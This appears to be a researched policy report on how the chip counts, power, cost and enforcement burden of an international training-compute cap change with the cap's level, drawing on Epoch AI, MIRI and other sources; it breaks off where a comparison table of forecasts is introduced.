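# How the cost of enforcing and verifying a training-compute cap changes with the level of the cap

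## What a compute cap is and what enforcing it involves

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. Developers may train models below the limit, either freely or under supervision. Several groups have proposed such a cap as the core of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and their proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The level determines whom an enforcer has to watch, because only a handful of companies could exceed a very high cap, while many organizations with modest hardware could exceed a very low one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and finds that none assesses whether its enforcement measures would keep working as the cap is lowered.

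### Training runs and their size

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, computers feed the model data and adjust the parameters little by little so that its output improves. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the run's training compute. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, a measure of computing speed.

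Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a data-center chip now some generations old, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the size of the run. At the same rate, 10^22 FLOP is a week's work for 53 such chips, and 10^27 FLOP is a week's work for more than five million. (Real runs take longer, because chips never reach their top speed for a whole run.)

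Developers train models in stages, which complicates counting the compute. Pre-training, a long first stage, produces a base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into one that can follow instructions, write code or solve problems. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and that regulators could not keep re-measuring a model that many downstream firms repeatedly fine-tune. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a cap that excludes it can miss large improvements. The EU's AI Act recommends counting the compute from all stages.

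OpenAI's first GPT model took 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) operations to train in 2018, and its GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) in 2026, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In September 2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. For the lower part of the scale, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses two well-known models with downloadable weights as reference points. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely.

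| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.8 × 10^19 | New York Times, via Parekh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | about 5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | New York Times, via Parekh |

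According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 3 was the first with more than 10^26, in February 2025. Most such figures are outsiders' estimates, because the leading labs keep their numbers secret from competitors. Anthropic made a partial exception on December 4, 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Leading models of the same year can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more in training compute, which matters a good deal when choosing where to set a cap.

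### Why limit compute and not capability

People worry about what a model can do, but a compute cap limits training FLOP because a developer can estimate it from the training plan before the run starts. MIRI objects to capping capabilities directly because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies renting out the chips can do this without learning the customer's trade secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that chips are physical objects that an authority can count, track or withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It also notes that the chips sit together in large clusters and that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.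 Compute also tracks cost, so a high cap doesn't affect small actors, though this advantage shrinks as the cap is lowered.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. Grok 4's developer pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but this comparison covers only the final run. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, counting the earlier experiments, and a cap on single runs does not restrict experiments that each stay below it.

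McCandlish drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's own figures. Much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, he said, and a regulatory line at 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, expecting the lower line to catch more of its own models. (He was talking about the point where regulation starts, and did not propose a ban.)

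The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, especially because the figures include post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models may well exclude the strongest ones. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that matching it with the newer methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP. His figures are only guesses, but he seems right that the relevant number is the compute a dangerous model needs, which may be much more than a typical good model needs.

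Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to do based on tests of the models themselves. They allow precautionary restrictions based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary, but they would not base a lasting prohibition on compute alone. A cap therefore relies more heavily on compute as a measure than the measure's academic defenders do.

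The main alternative to compute as the basis for a cap is currently perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that it does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so the same per-piece score means different things at the two companies. Probably the most serious drawback for an enforcer is that an inspector cannot work out a model's perplexity from a chip count or an electricity meter.

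Some people want a lower cap because algorithms keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a cap would have to drop tenfold roughly every two years to keep the same capability out of reach. Others want a wide safety margin from the start because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take.

### Cap, monitored threshold and registration threshold

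Proposals usually set more than one compute threshold, and MIRI's example agreement includes all three common kinds. It caps training at 10^24 FLOP, with a separate, lower cap for post-training. Its monitored threshold is 10^22 FLOP. For a run between the monitored threshold and the training cap, a developer must declare the run, get approval in advance, and allow the governing body to monitor and pause it.

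The registration threshold applies to hardware, whatever the owner uses it for. An enforcer needs this threshold because it cannot count the operations on chips it does not know about. MIRI's agreement sets it at a cluster of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that serves as the common unit for adding up different chips. The number 16 follows from the cap, since MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, far longer than any training run so far. But the same 16 chips could pass the monitored threshold in just over a week. For runs that small, the agreement depends on owners of unregistered chips coming forward.

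The registration threshold has to move with the cap. If negotiators cut the cap tenfold and leave the threshold where it is, an unregistered cluster can break the cap in a tenth of the time. MIRI concedes that higher thresholds would be more practical, since 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, and that a cluster of 16 chips is probably too small to monitor reliably. It decided to give practicality little weight.

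### The three tasks of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware sufficient to break the agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the work into three tasks, and a lower cap may affect each differently.

One task is to prevent violations at declared sites, which are the places with AI chips that the enforcing body knows about. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors have continuing physical access, tamper-proof cameras watch the machines, and instruments outside the chips measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared computation to check the declared result. If doubt remains, they switch the chips off, and as a last resort they shut down the whole site. Because this regime monitors every chip individually, Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to keep working under a lower cap,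 but to cost more because more actors would be able to break the rule.

The enforcer needs to track new chips from the factory through testing and packaging to installation at a declared site. The very narrow supply chain makes this easier. It depends on TSMC, the only three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and ASML, the only company that builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A lower cap makes theft more rewarding, because a smuggler needs fewer chips for a forbidden run, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which tracking itself stops working. If the cap were much lower, secret chip factories might become feasible, but even those would be easier to find than the small clusters the enforcer would also have to look for.

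The remaining task is to find the hidden sites with undeclared chips that were already in circulation when the agreement began, using satellites, electricity records, informants and sales documents. If the enforcer tracks new chips perfectly, it only has to do this search once, but every chip that leaks out of the supply chain prolongs the search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first, somewhere below the size of a large data center, because small sites look like any other building and there are so many buildings to search.

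They call the level at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. The idea is useful, but their ranking of the tasks is a technical judgment with some large omissions. They do not examine legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, which they accept may constrain enforcement before the technical limits do, or consumer graphics cards, which matter more the lower the cap is. A measure can also become too expensive or too unwelcome long before it stops working. The claim that the three tasks respond so differently to a lower cap still has to be checked against the evidence.

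### What to count

The burden of enforcement depends on the numbers of developers, data centers, chips and inspections, which need not grow at the same rate as the cap falls. Each covered developer has legal duties, and inspectors may have to visit each data center. If small developers all rent from the same few cloud companies, a lower cap could add hundreds of developers but hardly any data centers. The number of chips affects how much work it takes to track them and to search for hidden sites. The enforcer has to staff and pay for inspections, and their number depends on how many sites there are and how often each needs a visit.

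All of these numbers change over time, even under a fixed cap, so comparisons between cap levels need a date. Heim and Koessler expect that as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a growing number of poorly resourced actors will be able to reach any given threshold, making the rules more burdensome and oversight more costly.

Intrusiveness, meaning how far monitoring reaches into premises and activities, is harder to quantify. The UN board describes power meters and network monitors that could report how much energy the chips use and how much they communicate, without revealing anything about the computation itself. That may be enough for an inspector who only wants to know how large a run was. MIRI's agreement goes further for runs above its monitored threshold. Monitors would probably check that developers of these runs use only algorithms from before the agreement, which requires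 looking inside the run. Some governments may object to much less intrusive monitoring. The UN board warns that even a data center's location or total capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

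## Arithmetic: how many chips, how much power and how much money each cap corresponds to

To break a cap, a developer needs enough chips running for long enough. Each chip contributes its speed, multiplied by the share of that speed the run really uses and by the running time. Dividing the cap by one chip's contribution gives the number of chips:

chips = cap ÷ (speed per chip × share of speed used × running time)

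An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. No training run sustains that speed, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that a run achieves 40% of the peak. The evidence for this share is fairly thin, because Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 models when it broke down the growth of training compute into its causes.

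At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so it would reach a cap of 10^22 FLOP in about ten months. Each tenfold increase in the cap multiplies the number of chips needed to reach it in the same time by ten.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B provides a rough check on the assumed 40% utilization. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the run used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 16,384 H100s. The formula gives 68 days for such a run. Meta's record of hardware failures during the training covers 54 days, so 40% is at least in the right range.

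### The table

Power and cost follow from the number of chips. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the processors, memory and fans in its server also draw power. A standard server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, and Parshall finds that training jobs use about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. He adds 60% for cooling, within a range of 30% to 110%, which brings the total to 1.6 kW per chip. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, estimates the cost at about $50,000 per chip. He starts with $25,000 for an H100, then multiplies by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for connecting the servers into a cluster.

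| Cap (FLOP) | H100s for a one-year run | Power with cooling | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 130 MW | $4 billion |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 13 MW | $400 million |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1.3 MW | $40 million |
| 10^24 | 80 | 130 kW | $4 million |
| 10^23 | 8 | 13 kW | $400,000 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 1.6 kW | $50,000 |

American households use 1.2 kW on average, so the power in the top row could supply more than 100,000 homes, and the power in the bottom row slightly more than one. The eight chips at 10^23 fit in a single server. The largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days.

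The cost column gives the price of buying the hardware, which the owner can reuse. A developer who rents pays much less for a single run. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, a quarter of the figure in the table. That is about $1.40 per chip-hour for the 700,000 chip-hours that the formula gives.

These figures cover the resources needed for one forbidden run in a single cluster. An enforcer can't tell from them who owns such hardware or whether anyone could find it.

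### Number format and newer chips

Developers can store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. An H100 then performs 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed, so the chip count in every row halves. Most of the cheapest configurations that Rahman finds for an evader use 8-bit numbers, so an enforcer who calculates with the 16-bit speed may underestimate a cluster's computing speed by half.

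Newer chips would lower the figures in the power column. By Parshall's estimates, 16 H100s draw about 26 kW with cooling, while a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips does slightly more computing for 18 kW. A liquid-cooled set of the same generation needs about 15 kW. These newer systems use a third to nearly a half less electricity per unit of computing than the table shows, but that difference is much smaller than the tenfold difference between adjacent rows.

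### The longest run worth starting

Running time matters more than either of these, because a developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. The limit on a run's length is economic rather than physical. Hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow, so a developer who starts too early loses to one who waits and then trains faster.

Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, from 2022, turns this into a formula. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date. Starting T years before that date gives T years of computing, but with chips, methods and money that are worse by a factor of e^(−gT), where g is the combined yearly growth rate. The useful total is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Written out:

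T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of computing per dollar, g_S of algorithmic efficiency and g_I of spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a threefold yearly improvement is ln 3, or about 1.1.

For today's unregulated world, Rahman uses yearly growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.67, which gives a longest training run of about 4.5 months. For a world under a halt, he assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while spending grows by 3%. He chose these values after corresponding with the agreement's authors. The sum falls to 0.49, and the longest run grows to 740 days, or about two years.

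The result for today is sensitive to the inputs. Epoch AI has since left out rising budgets, arguing that developers can add newly bought chips mid-run, and gets a longer limit of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). It also finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects training runs to reach this limit around 2027. But Rahman's version of the formula gives only about three months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as some newer estimates suggest, and chips improve 49% a year, as Epoch AI now reports.

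By slowing progress, a halt therefore removes the main reason not to run a small cluster for years. A developer who can wait 740 days needs less than a fifth of the chips required for a 4.5-month run. For an evader who can't buy new chips, and so gets no hardware improvement, the formula gives an even longer run of 2.3 years. But a longer run also leaves more time for a whistleblower or an inspector to expose it, which Rahman expects to push evaders towards shorter runs.

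The number of H100s needed under different combinations of format and running time, always at 40% use, is as follows.

| Cap (FLOP) | 4.5 months, 16-bit | One year, 16-bit | One year, 8-bit | 740 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 210,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^26 | 21,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^25 | 2,100 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 10^24 | 210 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 10^23 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
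| 10^22 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

(A fraction means that one chip finishes early.) The numbers within a row differ by a factor of about eleven, slightly more than the gap between neighboring caps. Two people can therefore disagree tenfold about the size of cluster that threatens the same cap if one worries about a hurried developer and the other about a patient one. Parshall assumes a patient developer at 10^27 and estimates 20,000 H100s, which draw 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes, and occupy at least 5,000 square meters including cooling. The last column is the cautious one for an enforcer to plan with. Its numbers assume a single cluster, and a run spread over several sites needs more chips because it loses efficiency.

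### Why the registration threshold has to fall with the cap

An unregistered cluster should be too small to break the cap in any period an evader would consider. MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP is based on the chips running at their full 16-bit speed, which nobody could achieve. At 40% use, the run would take 1,829 days, or five years, with 16-bit numbers but two and a half years with 8-bit numbers, which makes the threshold less safe. At 50% use, the 8-bit run would take 731 days, so MIRI's figure is still reasonable for an efficient 8-bit run.

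The last column of the table above can serve as a list of registration thresholds, since it gives the smallest cluster that could exceed each cap within 740 days. For a cap of 10^24, that is 20 chips, and MIRI's threshold of 16 is just below it. Under a cap of 10^26, clusters of nearly 2,000 chips could be exempt.

Lower caps leave very little room to exempt small clusters. If negotiators cut the cap to 10^23 and kept the threshold at 16 chips, an unregistered cluster could break the cap in three months with 8-bit numbers, so the threshold would have to drop to about two chips. At 10^22, a single H100 could break the cap in less than five months. No cluster would be small enough to exempt, so somewhere between 10^24 and 10^22 the enforcer would have to switch from registering data centers and server rooms to registering individual chips.

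### Consumer graphics cards

At the lowest caps, data-center chips are no longer the only hardware that matters. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in January 2025, performs about 210 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s according to Nvidia's specifications, roughly a fifth as many as an H100. It draws up to 575 watts and had a launch price of $1,999. At 40% use, the lowest three rows become:

| Cap (FLOP) | RTX 5090s for a one-year run | Power, cards only | Cost, cards only |
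|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 380 | 220 kW | $750,000 |
| 10^23 | 38 | 22 kW | $75,000 |
| 10^22 | 4 | 2.3 kW | $8,000 |

The 80 H100s for a run at 10^24 would cost $2 million before servers and networking, more than twice as much as the gaming cards. But the cards would draw nearly four times as much electricity as the bare H100s. They also have less memory (32 gigabytes against 80) and slower connections to one another, so reaching 40% utilization would be difficult in a run on hundreds of them.

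MIRI set its monitored threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. That is unlikely, since a single RTX 5090 would have to train without a break for nearly four years to reach it. But someone could cross it deliberately in a year with four of these cards, or with two if they used 8-bit numbers. An enforcer who wanted to prevent this by controlling hardware would have to track ordinary gaming equipment.

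### Cheaper hardware

The cost of reaching a cap fixed by treaty falls over time. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing each year since 2023, after inflation. Prices per unit of computing hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly halved as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If the average rate continues, the hardware cost in every row will fall tenfold in a little under six years, so 10^24 FLOP would then cost what 10^23 costs now.

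Reaching the lowest caps in the table already takes far less hardware than it once did. Epoch AI suggested in 2024, without much confidence, that growth in training compute slowed around 2018 because going beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. One H100 can now perform 10^22 FLOP in under ten months. If hardware improved by only 6% a year, as Rahman assumes for a halt, a further tenfold fall in cost would take about 40 years.

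### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress lets a developer train a more capable model with the same 10^24 operations, but it does not make those operations cheaper. Researchers measure this progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites in the compute needed for a given performance was the standard estimate for several years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived it from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, finding that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists this result alongside a similar one for image recognition, a halving every nine months. Both results predate the spread of reasoning models, and the language study covers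 only pre-training.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) lists the paper's results as about sixfold a year from its main method, and tenfold and twentyfold from two alternatives. The article's own best guess is tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

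Scher (2025), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives the highest serious figure. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across all levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

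A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. The rates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which makes them hard to trust as measurements, and developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But even the commenter thought threefold was too low, and predicted that within a year a developer would match a certain DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of its compute.

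Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can repeat a known achievement with less compute. Catch-up happens partly through distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. I think catch-up is the right measure for a cap meant to keep developers below what existing models can do, since those models remain available to distill. For a cap meant to prevent something nobody has built yet, it probably overstates how quickly the compute needed will fall, because there is no stronger model to distill.

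Algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern design with one from before 2017 and found the modern one 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The advantage exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10^18. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on models trained with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year.

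This is the best evidence that a low cap erodes more slowly than a high one, but it is weak, because both groups worked far below the lowest cap in the table and Patel and Han used fairly easy benchmarks. Data also accounts for a large share of the progress in their result, which suggests that restricting research on algorithms may not be enough to freeze progress. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data only to some extent.

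There are signs that progress has sped up in 2026. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its base models predict a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since February than from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs also lower this error, so the series does not give a rate for algorithms alone. The 13-fold yearly fall in price that Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* does not give that rate either, because it concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

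I think threefold a year is now a cautious figure for the upper rows and tenfold a reasonable central one, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. The source of the tenfold estimate calls the evidence shoddy and notes that tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for two models with such similar designs.

### How fast a cap would have to fall

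If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor a each year, a cap that is meant to keep that capability out of reach has to fall at the same rate:

cap after t years = initial cap ÷ a^t

At threefold a year, the cap drops by one row of the table about every 25 months, and at tenfold a year, it drops by one row every year. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes for a halt with restrictions on research, a one-row drop takes almost six years. The next table gives the time until each cap would have to reach 10^22, where a single H100 is enough to break it. It uses the same rates for every row, so if small runs gain less from new methods, the lower caps would take somewhat longer to reach that level than the table shows.

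| Starting cap (FLOP) | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 28 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3.8 years |
| 10^26 | 23 years | 8 years | 4 years | 3.1 years |
| 10^25 | 17 years | 6 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^24 | 11 years | 4 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^23 | 6 years | 2 years | 1 year | 9 months |

Starting with a high cap gains little time, because a cap that falls tenfold a year drops from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP in three years. Enforcement measures suited to 80,000 chips would be out of date soon after the enforcer put them in place, and the registration threshold would have to fall with the cap.

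Negotiators could also leave the cap unchanged and accept that runs below it become more capable. Some of this improvement happens before an agreement even starts. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal, and expected runs at 10^24 FLOP to produce better models by then. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, such a run would match one that used 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP when the proposal was written.

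In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts algorithmic progress at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. He thinks that a cap cannot last more than a few months without some restrictions on AI research, and that ground lost to such research is almost impossible to recover. Control over compute would probably become infeasible, he thinks, if, for example, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows how much compute such a model needs now. If it were 10^24 FLOP, one RTX 5090 running for a year would be enough after about two and a half years of tenfold annual progress, five and a half years of threefold progress, or almost 15 years if progress were held to 50% a year.

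## Counts and forecasts of models and developers above each threshold

Nobody keeps an official register of training runs, so the best evidence on how many developers work at each level comes from Epoch AI, which searches press releases, leaderboards and download statistics for large models. In June 2025, its list of public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) made more than half of them. Seven of the 12 developers are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. Only two models have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI marks the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

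The counts are much larger at 10^23 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely to exceed that threshold. Fourteen months earlier, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) had found 81 confirmed models above it and another 86 that might exceed it. The known total therefore roughly doubled, though some of the additions may be older models that the earlier search missed.

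Epoch AI has not sorted the 324 models by developer. At 10^25 there were 2.75 models per developer, and if the ratio were the same at 10^23, there would be roughly 120 developers. The true number could be lower because large companies also release many small models (Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable ones at this scale by April 2024), or higher because some universities and startups have only one model each.

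| Threshold (FLOP) | Known public models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 (June 2025) | 2 |
| 10^25 | 33 (June 2025) | 12 |
| 10^24 | about 100 (interpolated) | perhaps 40 |
| 10^23 | at least 324 (May 2025) | perhaps 120 |
| 10^22 | "hundreds" (2024) | unknown |

A lower cap also covers developers in more countries. The 81 models of 2024 came from 18 countries, with 43 from the United States and 19 from China. Companies made 71 of them, universities and government institutions made two each, and companies and universities made the other six together. Anyone could download nearly half of the models, and most of these were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

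### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer discloses the hardware instead, the chip formula from the previous section can be reversed to give training compute. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute this way, from the number of chips and the length of the run.

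Many leading developers don't publish the information needed to calculate a model's training compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median of these estimates across all benchmarks. It leaves less efficient models out of the fit because recent models get better scores from the same compute.

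When the method was tested on models whose known training compute had been withheld, its estimates from the scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Qwen2.5-72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The method does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also use a lot of compute when answering, or for video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI put OpenAI's Sora on the list because viewers preferred its videos to those of a Meta model trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had plenty of chips.

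A 2.2-fold error matters a good deal near a threshold. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, 12 are at or below 2.2 × 10^25. Five of the 12 developers (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia) have no model above that level, so a slightly higher threshold would leave seven developers. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 but could be above it. If all of them were, the list would have 55 entries.

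The wider database is less precise still. Epoch AI considers its "confident" compute figures accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. A speculative figure of 10^25 could mean a true value anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. An enforcer would have much better data under an agreement with mandatory declarations, so these errors mostly affect anyone planning its staff and budget beforehand.

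### Forecasting from total compute

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold up to 2028. They begin with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of the 6.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's historical data and a 3.4-fold forecast, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They admit the weighting is subjective.

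Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of this compute will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Developers use the rest to serve customers and run experiments. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest one, Google's Gemini Ultra, and about 9% went into models between a hundredth and a tenth its size. The split was similar in the other years since 2017, so Kumar and Manning assume it will continue.

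The forecast also depends on the largest training run's share of each year's compute. GPT-3 took 46% of all the training compute recorded for 2020, while the largest model of 2022 took 15% of that year's total. For future years, the forecast draws the share at random from between 5% and 50%. It then draws models of random size from each size class until they use up that class's compute, counts the models above each threshold, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times.

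The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). The number of new models above each threshold is also forecast to rise every year, so a regulator with a fixed threshold would have more work each year.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the true counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years.

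### Forecasting from the largest run

Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate the same kind of number. It first projects the size of the largest training run by multiplying growth in spending on the biggest cluster (about threefold a year), computing per dollar (1.3-fold a year) and the length of runs (13% a year at first). In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the cluster for it costs $200 billion by 2030.

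They then project the number of notable models released each year, which has grown by 18% a year since 2010. A model counts as notable if it set a record, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or mattered historically. The researchers draw each future model's size from the historical spread of sizes below the year's largest run, adjusted so that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest grows by 11% a year, to 11 in 2030.

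The conservative and aggressive scenarios change three inputs. In the conservative scenario, spending on a single cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. In the aggressive scenario, a single cluster costs $1 trillion, and 56 models a year come within that range. Epoch AI calculates that training the aggressive scenario's models would need about 700 GW of power in 2030, around 14 times as much as in the median scenario, and considers this plausible but unlikely.

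The next table compares the two forecasts. The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals, and those for Epoch AI span its conservative and aggressive scenarios.

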